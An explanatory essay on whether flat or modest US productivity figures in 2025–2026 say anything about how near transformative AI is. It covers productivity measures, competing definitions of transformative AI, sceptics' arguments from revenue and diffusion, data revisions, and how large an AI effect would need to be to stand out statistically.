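# Whether today's AI productivity evidence says anything about transformative capability

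## What is being measured and what is being predicted

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters with "short timelines" think it will probably arrive within about ten years. Economists try to measure what AI already does for the economy, mainly through productivity, the amount an economy produces from the labour and equipment it uses. Sceptics of short timelines argue that if AI were about to transform the economy, it would already be producing large measured productivity gains, and that nobody can find them.

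The contrast they point to is real. In December 2026 the leading models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Yet in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four economists at the US Federal Reserve judged that AI had so far had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth. They finished most of their analysis in June, and they thought the recent pickup in US productivity came more from causes that predate generative AI (AI that produces text, code and images). Whether this counts against short timelines depends first on what the economists measure and what the forecasters predict.

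### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by all measured inputs combined, so TFP growth is the output growth that added labour and capital do not account for.

Suppose a workshop that makes 1,000 tables a year reorganises its floor and makes 1,050 with the same hours and machines. Labour productivity rises by 5 per cent, and so does total factor productivity (TFP), since no input changed. Now suppose the workshop instead keeps its old layout and hours and reaches 1,050 tables by buying 15 per cent more machinery. Labour productivity again rises by 5 per cent. But if machinery makes up a third of the workshop's costs (leaving aside wood and glue), 15 per cent more of it should yield about 5 per cent more output, so the extra machinery accounts for the gain and TFP does not change.

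A handbook chapter of the US statistical agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, ties the two measures together:

growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × growth in workforce skills)

AI can raise labour productivity through capital per hour or through TFP. A cloud company that doubles its data centres and sells twice as much computing raises labour productivity through capital per hour, and TFP may not change. A law firm that gets more work out of the same staff and software raises TFP. But TFP is a residual, so it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from weak firms to strong ones. Because the accounts don't record AI's contribution separately, attributing a rise in either measure to AI requires a further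 argument.

The headline US productivity figure covers only the nonfarm business sector. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, that sector made up about 76 per cent of GDP in 2023. The figure excludes government, private households and the non-profit bodies that serve households, because statisticians estimate their output mostly from what their workers earn, which implies almost no productivity growth whatever happens. If AI helps a state school teach better, the headline figure will not reflect it. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector has grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since 1947, and any AI effect has to be distinguishable from that ordinary growth.

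### Two senses of "transformative"

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky meant AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept underestimating the size of this transition, and Open Philanthropy complained in a later note that people confused it with business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the difference, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than any change around the Black Death or the two world wars.

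That comparison is too loose to check a forecast against, so writers use more definite tests instead. These tests concern either growth or automation.

Two people who both expect "transformative AI" by 2035 may have very different economies in mind, because definitions of the term differ. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined it as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now. An Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth translated this into world output growing by roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. Economists tend to set a lower threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), sets it at total factor productivity (TFP) growth of at least three to five times the historical average. TFP normally grows more slowly than output per hour,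 so even five times the US average would be less than about 10 per cent a year.

The automation test concerns what AI is able to do. In Karnofsky's more detailed definition, AI qualifies if it can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. It can also qualify by doing all the work of human scientists in developing some other transformative technology, or through an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set a stricter standard, requiring machines to outperform people at every economically valuable task. They write that such machines would fully automate human labour "if implemented", and much of the dispute over productivity data is about that condition.

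Karnofsky noted that the detailed definition does not strictly imply the looser one, and a hypothetical case shows how far growth could lag behind ability. Suppose a system goes on sale in January that can do half of all paid work, measured by wages, at a tenth of the human price. It passes the automation test on the day of release. But firms must wait for contracts to end, rebuild software and satisfy regulators, so by December they have handed over only 2 per cent of the work it could do. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, so half of all paid work is worth 30 per cent of it, and 2 per cent of that is 0.6 per cent. Saving nine-tenths of that amount adds a little over half of one per cent to output, and only if the people displaced find other work of equal value. An economist studying that year's data could easily report a null result, meaning an effect that is zero or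 too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Growth of 20 per cent a year might follow a decade later, or might never come if institutions such as courts and hospitals kept the system out.

A high price can create the same gap. The forecaster Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes an AI with human-level general ability that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It would be a momentous invention but would add little to GDP until its cost fell a long way. It would also fail Karnofsky's automation test, which includes a cost condition, even though many people would say human-level AI had arrived.

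Cotra's definition, as Kokotajlo quotes it, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. It therefore tests capability, using growth as the unit of measurement, and the imaginary system released in January might pass at once while actual growth stayed flat. The short version in the explosive-growth report omits this assumption, so it tests what happens in the economy, and the same system would fail it for years. A flat productivity series is direct evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but inferring from it what AI will soon be able to do takes several more steps.

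### From a test score to the national accounts

People in this debate often don't distinguish between what a model can do in a test, what it does in real work, what firms gain from that work, and what national statistics record.

In a test of contract review, a model might be given a hundred contracts with known faults and find ninety-five of them. In a law office, the faults are not known in advance, a crucial side letter may be in somebody's inbox, and a lawyer who is responsible for the advice reads the output before it goes out. An hour's review might then take forty-five minutes, which is a smaller improvement in real work than the test score suggested. The firm gains only if it uses the saved time to review more contracts, reduce paid hours or give better advice that clients pay for. If its deals are mostly held up waiting for the other side's signature, it will close no more of them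 this year than last. Even if the firm does gain, the gain may not appear in official statistics. If the firm charges the same fee for a more thorough review and the price index does not capture the improvement, measured output does not change.

Losses occur at each of these steps. Carollo and colleagues accept that models are improving quickly on the available benchmarks, but say it is difficult to translate measured capabilities into real-world productivity. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers the step from use to company results. It reports a survey of some 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About two-thirds used AI, but for only about an hour and a half a week, and nearly 90 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The low usage partly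 explains the lack of effect. Even if AI doubled the speed of work during that hour and a half, a forty-hour week would yield less than 4 per cent more work.

At the last step, a large benefit can still go uncounted. Rogelberg also describes a study of internet browsing by 200,000 US households, in which generative AI made online chores such as job hunting and travel planning 76 to 176 per cent more efficient. People spent the saved time with friends or watching television. They are better off, but hardly any of this gain enters GDP, which leaves out most of what households do for themselves. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on the same problem in the market economy, where GDP tends to miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

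National statistics can overstate AI's effect as well as understate it. The figures can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Federal Reserve economists think they recently did, and a careless reader may credit AI with the increase.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, shows how much the middle steps matter. Its model of the US economy has separate inputs for the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, how much each use gains, and how far it automates work instead of helping the worker. With cautious values, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. With extreme values, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP is 32 per cent higher and growing by 15 per cent a year. The paper gives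 no probabilities for these scenarios. A benchmark score bears mainly on the first input and perhaps the third, and it is a poor guide to how many firms will use AI.

### General-purpose technologies and Solow's remark

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after it exists. It matters most for what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which serve most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Carollo and colleagues list much the same three features and find all of them in AI: adoption is high and growing, the core models are improving fast, and new products such as coding assistants and specialised chips are appearing around them. In their account, general-purpose technologies differ from ordinary innovations because they add significantly to productivity growth for many years, which leaves open when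 that growth starts.

Computers are the usual example. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, whose method of growth accounting lies behind the official TFP figures, wrote in a *New York Times* book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the less famous sentence just before it, in which Solow observed that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. In the United States, productivity growth had dropped from 2.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 per cent afterwards.

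Growth did pick up, by about 1.5 percentage points between 1995 and 2005, and many economists took this as the delayed benefit of computers. Acemoglu and colleagues questioned this. They compared 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and found that output per worker had grown faster in those that invested more heavily in information technology. But without the industries that make computers, the advantage peaked at a few percentage points in the late 1990s and was gone by 2009. Where output per worker did rise faster, it was because employment fell even more quickly than output, which is not what one would expect in a productivity boom. Their data cover only manufacturing, and they allow that the gains may have come elsewhere. Still, the computer precedent is better evidence that an important technology can go decades without visible gains than of how much the users of computers,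 as opposed to the makers, eventually gained.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, updated the remark in a line quoted in 2026: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." The line can be used to cast doubt on the technology or to point out that the same was true of computers in 1987. Korinek and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the labour market, where AI's effects have been muted while its use has grown rapidly. They write that either the effects will stay small or the economy is at the very beginning of something much more extreme. In their model, the scenarios hardly diverge before 2027.

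## The sceptics' inference and its four premises

Sceptics of short timelines rarely spell out every step of their inference from missing productivity gains. It needs four premises:

1. Measured gains from AI are small.
2. If AI were close to transformative, its present versions would already be very useful.
3. Such usefulness would show quickly in output and spending.
4. Transformation will come through the broad economy, as AI takes on more and more of the ordinary work of most industries.

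If all four hold, transformative AI is not near.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that if transformation were near, large gains would already be visible. Premise 1 is that they are not. Premise 4 is needed to rule out a case in which premise 2 would be false. Suppose AI became excellent at AI research while staying mediocre at bookkeeping, nursing and sales. A few thousand people in a handful of companies would notice, and national statistics would barely move. Yet if the faster research soon produced much better systems, transformation could be close while AI was still of little use to most firms. Anyone who doubts premise 4 therefore has a reason to doubt premise 2 as well.

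The inference also depends on what "close" means. Premise 2 is much easier to believe of a system that will arrive next year than of one that is nine years away. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 has a short timeline but can still agree that the models of 2026 are crude. The inference is therefore strongest against people who expect transformation in 2027 or 2028.

### Flat productivity despite wide use

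Premise 1 has support from people who take no position on timelines. In testimony to the US Senate in June, Rinehart (2026) described research that finds large but uneven gains on individual tasks. Rinehart said those gains do not automatically turn into measurable productivity or higher wages, because adoption is uneven and firms have to make other investments before AI pays off. Both obstacles would also delay the gains from a much more capable system, so the testimony gives some reason to doubt premise 3.

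François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing machine intelligence, drew a sceptical conclusion from the national figures in August 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *AI productivity gains not showing up in economic data* (2025), Chollet cited a survey in which 45.9 per cent of US workers were using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Yet labour productivity was growing more slowly than in 2020. Chollet contrasted this with what he called a consensus in 2023 that the technology would make workers ten times as productive. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the tenfold claim had never been widespread, and that in 2023 people were still arguing about whether language models could reason at all.

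If Brown's answer is correct, AI researchers did not break a promise. But it does not explain why the gains are missing, and premise 1 does not depend on what anyone promised.

Chollet's figures are strong evidence against tenfold gains but weak evidence against smaller ones. If 45.9 per cent of workers had become ten times as productive, US output would have risen about fivefold. A 4 per cent gain among the same workers would have raised output by about 1.8 per cent, or 0.7 of a percentage point a year over the two and a half years between ChatGPT's release and the survey. Ordinary variation in productivity growth could hide that. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline because the pandemic closed restaurants and other businesses with low output per hour, which raised average output per hour among people still at work.

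Other sceptics treat missing productivity gains as one ground among many. A typical list from 2025 also included the models' failure at puzzles that most people find easy, slow progress in robotics, and stock prices that did not seem to reflect an expectation of human-level AI within five years. This kind of argument can survive an error in one item, but the items overlap. If the same weakness makes models fail at simple puzzles and disappoint in offices, the missing gains mostly confirm what the puzzles already showed, and treating them as separate evidence counts that weakness twice.

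### Low revenue at the AI companies

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel based the argument on spending on AI. Spending is timelier evidence than productivity, because firms pay for a model as they use it, while a gain in output may take years to appear in the national accounts.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, begins by arguing that a human-level system would fit easily into a firm. It could read a company's messages and shared files in minutes. Employers can't be sure in advance whether a new hire will be any good, but once they had found a system that worked well, they could run any number of copies of it. Patel also borrows a comparison from the writer Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy at once and that human-level AI could do the same.

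Firms would therefore buy such systems quickly. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would be willing to spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was too low by a factor of about ten thousand. He concluded that the models could not do the work, and dismissed talk of slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities".

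A factor of ten thousand was too large even then. Tens of trillions of dollars divided by ten thousand is a few billion, and Anthropic alone was already earning more than that. Figures in the comments on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 essay by Schubert, imply that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026.

The trillions are a questionable yardstick too, because the AI companies did not own enough computers to replace the world's knowledge workers. A later guess by Dwarkesh Patel allows a rough correction. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel (no relation), he guessed that a gigawatt of computing could run the equivalent of a million white-collar workers. At $100,000 each, they would earn $100 billion a year. Anthropic had less than two gigawatts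 at the start of 2026, so if its models had matched such workers and cost the same, it could have earned at most about $200 billion, or twenty times its real revenue. Dwarkesh Patel thought full human-level ability might bring in several times more per gigawatt, which would make the gap closer to a hundredfold.

Revenue also understates how useful the models are. Dylan Patel said in the interview that customers keep most of the value, and that the trading firm Jane Street, for example, gains far more from the models than it pays for them. Even so, a shortfall of twenty to a hundred times supports the view that the models of late 2025 could not replace knowledge workers, though much less strongly than a factor of ten thousand would. Revenue has since grown much faster than Patel expected.

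Not all sceptics accept revenue as a measure of progress. One objected, in a comment on Schubert's essay, that narrow AI can make a great deal of money without leading to human-level AI. Another commenter, who put the world's knowledge work at about $35 trillion a year, replied that AI revenue of even $1 trillion to $3 trillion, still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence that human-level or transformative AI had arrived. The sceptic's objection is compatible with Patel's argument, since human-level AI might guarantee high revenue without being the only way to get it. But if low revenue makes human-level AI less likely, high revenue must make it more likely, though perhaps only a little.

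Patel also doubted the models because they do not learn on the job, a reason that does not depend on revenue. In the December essay, he described a dinner at which a biologist talked about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job consists of hundreds of such small judgements, which change from day to day. Nobody could profitably build a training programme for each one. A person learns them from experience and a few words of correction.

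An essay from the previous June, Patel (2025), gives an example from the podcast. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated them five out of ten. A new human assistant might start out no better, but would improve. By December Patel had noticed that AI companies were paying for environments in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel reasoned that this practice would be pointless if the companies expected their models to be able to learn such tasks on the job soon.

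One passage in the December essay counts against premise 2. Patel observes that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, whereas all copies of a model are about equally able. Comparing a model with the median worker therefore exaggerates its value. But once models match the best people, "their impact might be quite explosive". If Patel is right, AI could remain only modestly useful until shortly before it transformed the economy.

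### Three conclusions of different strength

Sceptics use the missing gains to support three claims, which are easy to run together:

- Today's models are not human-level workers.
- Models that are human-level workers are still years away.
- Even human-level models would change the economy slowly.

The claim about today's models needs the least support, only premises 1 and 3. If human-level AI workers that companies could rent by the million would quickly show up in output and spending, then small gains mean that no such workers exist yet. This doesn't depend on how useful AI should be a few years before it reaches human level, or on how transformation will come about.

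There is also direct evidence for it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a Stockholm café where the company Andon Labs has put an AI system in charge. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no means of cooking, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin points out that many new cafés run by people fail too. On AA-Briefcase, a test in which models attempt a month's work in fields such as product management, the best model in July 2026 completed every part of a task only about 3 per cent of the time, far less often than a competent office worker would.

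To get from there to the claim that human-level models are years away, a sceptic has to say how fast the gap will close. Suppose the twentyfold gap in Anthropic's revenue measured how far its models fell short of human workers. Closing it would take a little over four doublings of the models' usefulness. That would take about two years if usefulness doubled every six months, and about thirteen if it doubled every three years. The size of the gap on a single date is compatible with either rate. Premise 2 is supposed to supply the missing claim about speed, by ruling out a model that is still of modest use today and human-level soon afterwards. Premise 2 in turn depends on premise 4.

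Patel's change of mind shows how much the argument depends on premise 4. In the December 2025 essay, Patel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in the next decade or two", and defined it as AI that could completely automate, say, 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. This is an automation test, similar to Karnofsky's. On the Limitless Podcast some months earlier, Patel had put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 per cent. So the best-known version of the revenue argument came from someone who thought human-level AI was more likely than not within fifteen years.

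In the December essay, Patel also considered the objection that AI might automate AI research first, and that the automated researchers would then solve the problem of learning on the job. He found this very implausible because people had worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated researchers would themselves lack the learning abilities of a child.

Less than a year later Patel accepted the objection. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that by 2030 it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Patel's reasons were largely AI's sudden success in mathematics and reports of how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven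 days afterwards, still maintains that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that their inability to learn holds back their productivity. OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, Patel says, but can't edit the podcast's videos. However, researchers can often check automatically whether a change to an AI system has improved it, much as they can check a proof. Patel therefore expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at most jobs, and expects that research to produce the missing general abilities. Patel has kept the claim about today's models but rejected premise 4, and so has given up the longer forecast.

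Some well-informed people still hold the longer forecast. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil debated Kokotajlo, who thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems can keep improving themselves very rapidly with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data. Erdil gave that a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent. Their disagreement is about premise 4, so neither needs to dispute a productivity figure to hold his view.

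Wiblin thinks progress could still take until the mid-2030s and gives four reasons, none of which is the lack of productivity gains. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided. Current training methods may be unable to produce some crucial ability, such as learning from few examples. Training on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. A shortage of computing power might hold back even fully automated research. Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government. Christiano wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that there were no longer "strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". He had presumably seen the flat productivity figures and did not regard them as such an indicator.

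The claim that even human-level AI would change the economy slowly is different in kind, because people can make it without doubting that AI will reach that level. Someone who holds it could agree with Kokotajlo about AI's capabilities in 2027 and still expect ordinary economic growth in 2035. That person would have a short timeline by the automation test and be a sceptic only by the growth test.

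This claim also fits badly with the inference from missing gains. If human-level AI would take decades to show up in the statistics, premise 3 is false, and the absence of gains in today's statistics reveals little about how capable today's models are. Patel saw this in December 2025, and attacked the appeal to slow diffusion because it would explain the missing gains even if the models were capable. A sceptic who believes in slow diffusion can still argue that present systems are weak, but must rely on evidence like the Stockholm café's bank balance instead of the productivity figures.

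## What the productivity statistics show and could show

In the third quarter of 2026, businesses in the US nonfarm sector produced 2.4 per cent more per hour of work than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The agency's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1 per cent. Both headline figures are close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947, so neither suggests that a technology is remaking the economy.

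Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. During the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year, according to the economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). The dispute is over how much of the increase since 2019, about 0.8 percentage points a year, AI caused, if any.

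Productivity growth varies enough by sector to support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. In the same December release, output per hour rose by 5.0 per cent over the year at nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of US GDP, and fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. The corporate figure is preliminary, and the agency calculates it from companies' costs and incomes, so most economists debate the nonfarm total instead.

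### Whether AI started the pickup

Syverson dates the faster productivity growth from mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had passed. ChatGPT came out only that November, and AI investment was still small relative to the economy. The timing better fits a change that began during the pandemic, when Americans started changing jobs and founding businesses at a much higher rate. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also date most of the pickup to before generative AI.

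Neither paper concludes that AI will stay unimportant. Syverson points out that AI could be adding to growth now even if something else started the pickup. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and say growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use it.

If AI caused the pickup in productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI. The relationship was positive, but there are so few sectors that chance could explain it. Retail weakened it most, because retailers use little AI but their productivity accelerated sharply. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits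 that dropping an inconvenient sector is statistically risky.

In the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, CSIS economist Philip Luck tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None of the six predicted where growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022, or where productivity accelerated up to 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2020 and 2021 did predict the slowdown in hours. Luck argues that firms kept staff in the pandemic while they waited for demand to recover, then let their payrolls shrink relative to output. This raises output per hour without any new technology. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year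 to about 5 per cent.

Luck's account fits 2022 to 2024 better than 2026. A firm can eliminate its surplus of staff only once, but output per hour was still growing at 2.4 per cent four years after the pickup began. The industry data also end in 2024, before AI systems that can do long tasks on their own were widely used. Luck says the result rules out effects large enough to affect whole industries by 2024, but not effects within individual firms.

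The US national accounts have no line for AI, so government statisticians can't measure its effect on productivity directly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, estimated the effect indirectly. In its main model, AI raises productivity, but this result was less robust under a different assumption about when AI became pervasive. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found no meaningful relationship across the economy, but did find gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses.

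### Four readings of the same figures

The most optimistic reading came from Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. In a February article described by Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, he estimated that US productivity had risen by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He based this on a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had still grown at a healthy pace, so he inferred that each hour of work had produced more. He took this as a sign that firms were starting to see returns on their earlier investment in AI.

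Official figures published a few weeks later gave the claim mixed support. Output per hour rose by 2.8 per cent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, very close to Brynjolfsson's number. But the average for 2025 was only 2.2 per cent above the average for 2024, compared with a 3.0 per cent rise the year before, so by that measure productivity growth slowed in the year it was supposed to have taken off.

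Brynjolfsson said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend. Data for three more quarters have come out since. Fleming's *Q1 2026* reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The rates for the next two quarters were 2.1 and 4.9 per cent. The three rates average about 2.6 per cent, so the faster growth has continued but not accelerated.

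Jason Furman, who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, says AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to output per hour since 2019 (quoted in Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"). That is less than a tenth of a point a year. He does not think AI explains most of the recent growth. He expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5 per cent a year, and dismisses the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

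The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the pickup nearly disappears once the figures are adjusted for how hard people and machines are being worked. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) compares the headline growth rate of 1.8 per cent for the last quarter of 2025 with a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that makes this adjustment and rose by 0.2 per cent over the year. If a busy warehouse runs its forklifts for sixteen hours a day instead of eight, it moves more goods with the same equipment, and ordinary statistics record a rise in efficiency even though nobody has invented or improved anything. The bank estimates how much of the growth came from such changes and subtracts it.

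Frey's 1.8 per cent is a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, while the 0.2 per cent covers a full year. Over that same year, headline output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent, so the gap is wider than Frey suggests. But Frey calls the adjusted series labour productivity, and the linked page is for total factor productivity (TFP), which also excludes what workers gain from having more equipment. Part of the gap is therefore a real gain from investment. Luck gives a later figure for adjusted TFP, a rise of 0.07 per cent over the year to the first quarter of 2026.

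Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, takes the bleakest view. He told Feng that growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026, with the same workers and equipment producing less. Official TFP, which does not adjust for how hard people and machines work, rose by about 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025, so it does not support so bleak a view of those years. He was also speaking in July, before the strong third quarter.

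Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Brynjolfsson and Furman use output per hour, which has grown at a good pace. Frey and Mihov use total factor productivity (TFP), which has grown slowly after adjusting for how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment. Both can be true if output per hour has grown mainly because businesses have given their workers more capital.

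### How building data centres raises GDP

AI companies and their suppliers have been spending heavily on data centres, which can raise GDP and output per hour before anyone has used AI to do a job better. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) trace how the AI boom enters the national accounts and give data centres the main role.

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, paying American firms $4 billion for the building, wiring and installation and buying $6 billion of servers from abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, even if the servers go unused for a year.

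Output per hour also rises if the American part of the work produces more per hour than the economy's average. If that work yields $150 of output per hour and the average is $100, the average goes up even though nobody is working faster. The investment manager GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) attributes much of the recent pickup to AI investment, which adds to output but needs little labour, while total employment has hardly grown. Once a data centre is running, it raises output per hour again by adding to capital per hour.

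Extra capital of this kind need not raise TFP, which would explain why the two measures have diverged. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows that output per hour and TFP rose together for most of the period just after the pandemic, and that output per hour has since grown faster than TFP while AI investment surged. It suggests that workers have gained better tools but that broader gains in efficiency have not yet arrived. Furman likewise told Feng that AI still affects the US economy mainly through demand, because building data centres pushes up prices and employment. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes indicators for telling when AI's effects have spread beyond investment, and finds limited signs so far of a broad transformation.

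Imported servers also make the quarterly figures less reliable. An imported machine should have no effect on GDP, because it is subtracted as an import and added as investment or inventory, but the two entries may not match. In early 2025, businesses rushed to import goods ahead of new tariffs. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) describes how these imports took a large amount off measured growth in the first quarter. The goods were still in the country and should have shown up elsewhere in the accounts.

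### How revisions changed the verdict

In January 2026, the official estimate put growth in output per hour at 1.9 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2025. Growth had averaged 2.0 per cent a year since the end of 2019, so there was little to attribute to AI.

After correcting its count of jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025, but left output unchanged. The revision appeared in the March 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs*. Together with the growth recorded in the last quarter of 2025, it raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Alex Imas, who keeps a running summary of the research in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had written that AI's gains were not yet visible in national data, but after the revision he saw signs of them. Imas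 adds that Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson that AI was contributing. Furman calculated at the time that output per hour was 2.2 per cent above what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. If AI has added half a point, as Furman later estimated, it accounts for about a quarter of that surplus.

Later revisions both lowered and raised the estimates. The agency first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8 per cent and later cut the estimate to 1.8, according to Trading Economics' *United States Nonfarm Productivity QoQ*. In December 2026 it raised the third-quarter rate from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, attributes the change to government statisticians raising their estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. The revision raised measured productivity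 growth over the past year by 0.3 of a percentage point, as much as many economists expect AI to add in a year.

### How large an effect could stand out

Even perfectly accurate figures would vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The yearly index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED data library, implies that output per hour grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year from 1988 to 2019, with a standard deviation of 1.27 percentage points. Growth was 4.4 per cent in 1992 and 0.2 per cent the year after. It was 4.4 per cent again in 2009, during a deep recession, because employers cut hours faster than output fell.

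Suppose AI adds the same amount to growth every year. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the longer the effect lasts, the easier it is to see. By the usual convention, it stands out once it is at least twice its standard error, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. Normal growth is itself only an estimate from 32 years of data, which adds some uncertainty. An effect that has lasted n years therefore stands out if it is larger than

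2 × 1.27 × √(1/n + 1/32) percentage points a year

The same calculation for TFP uses the matching FRED index. Its growth averaged 0.8 per cent over the same years, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. The results below are rounded up to whole years.

| AI's contribution to annual growth | Years before it stands out in output per hour | Years before it stands out in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | Never | Never |
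| 1 point | 9 | 4 |
| 3 points | 1 | 1 |

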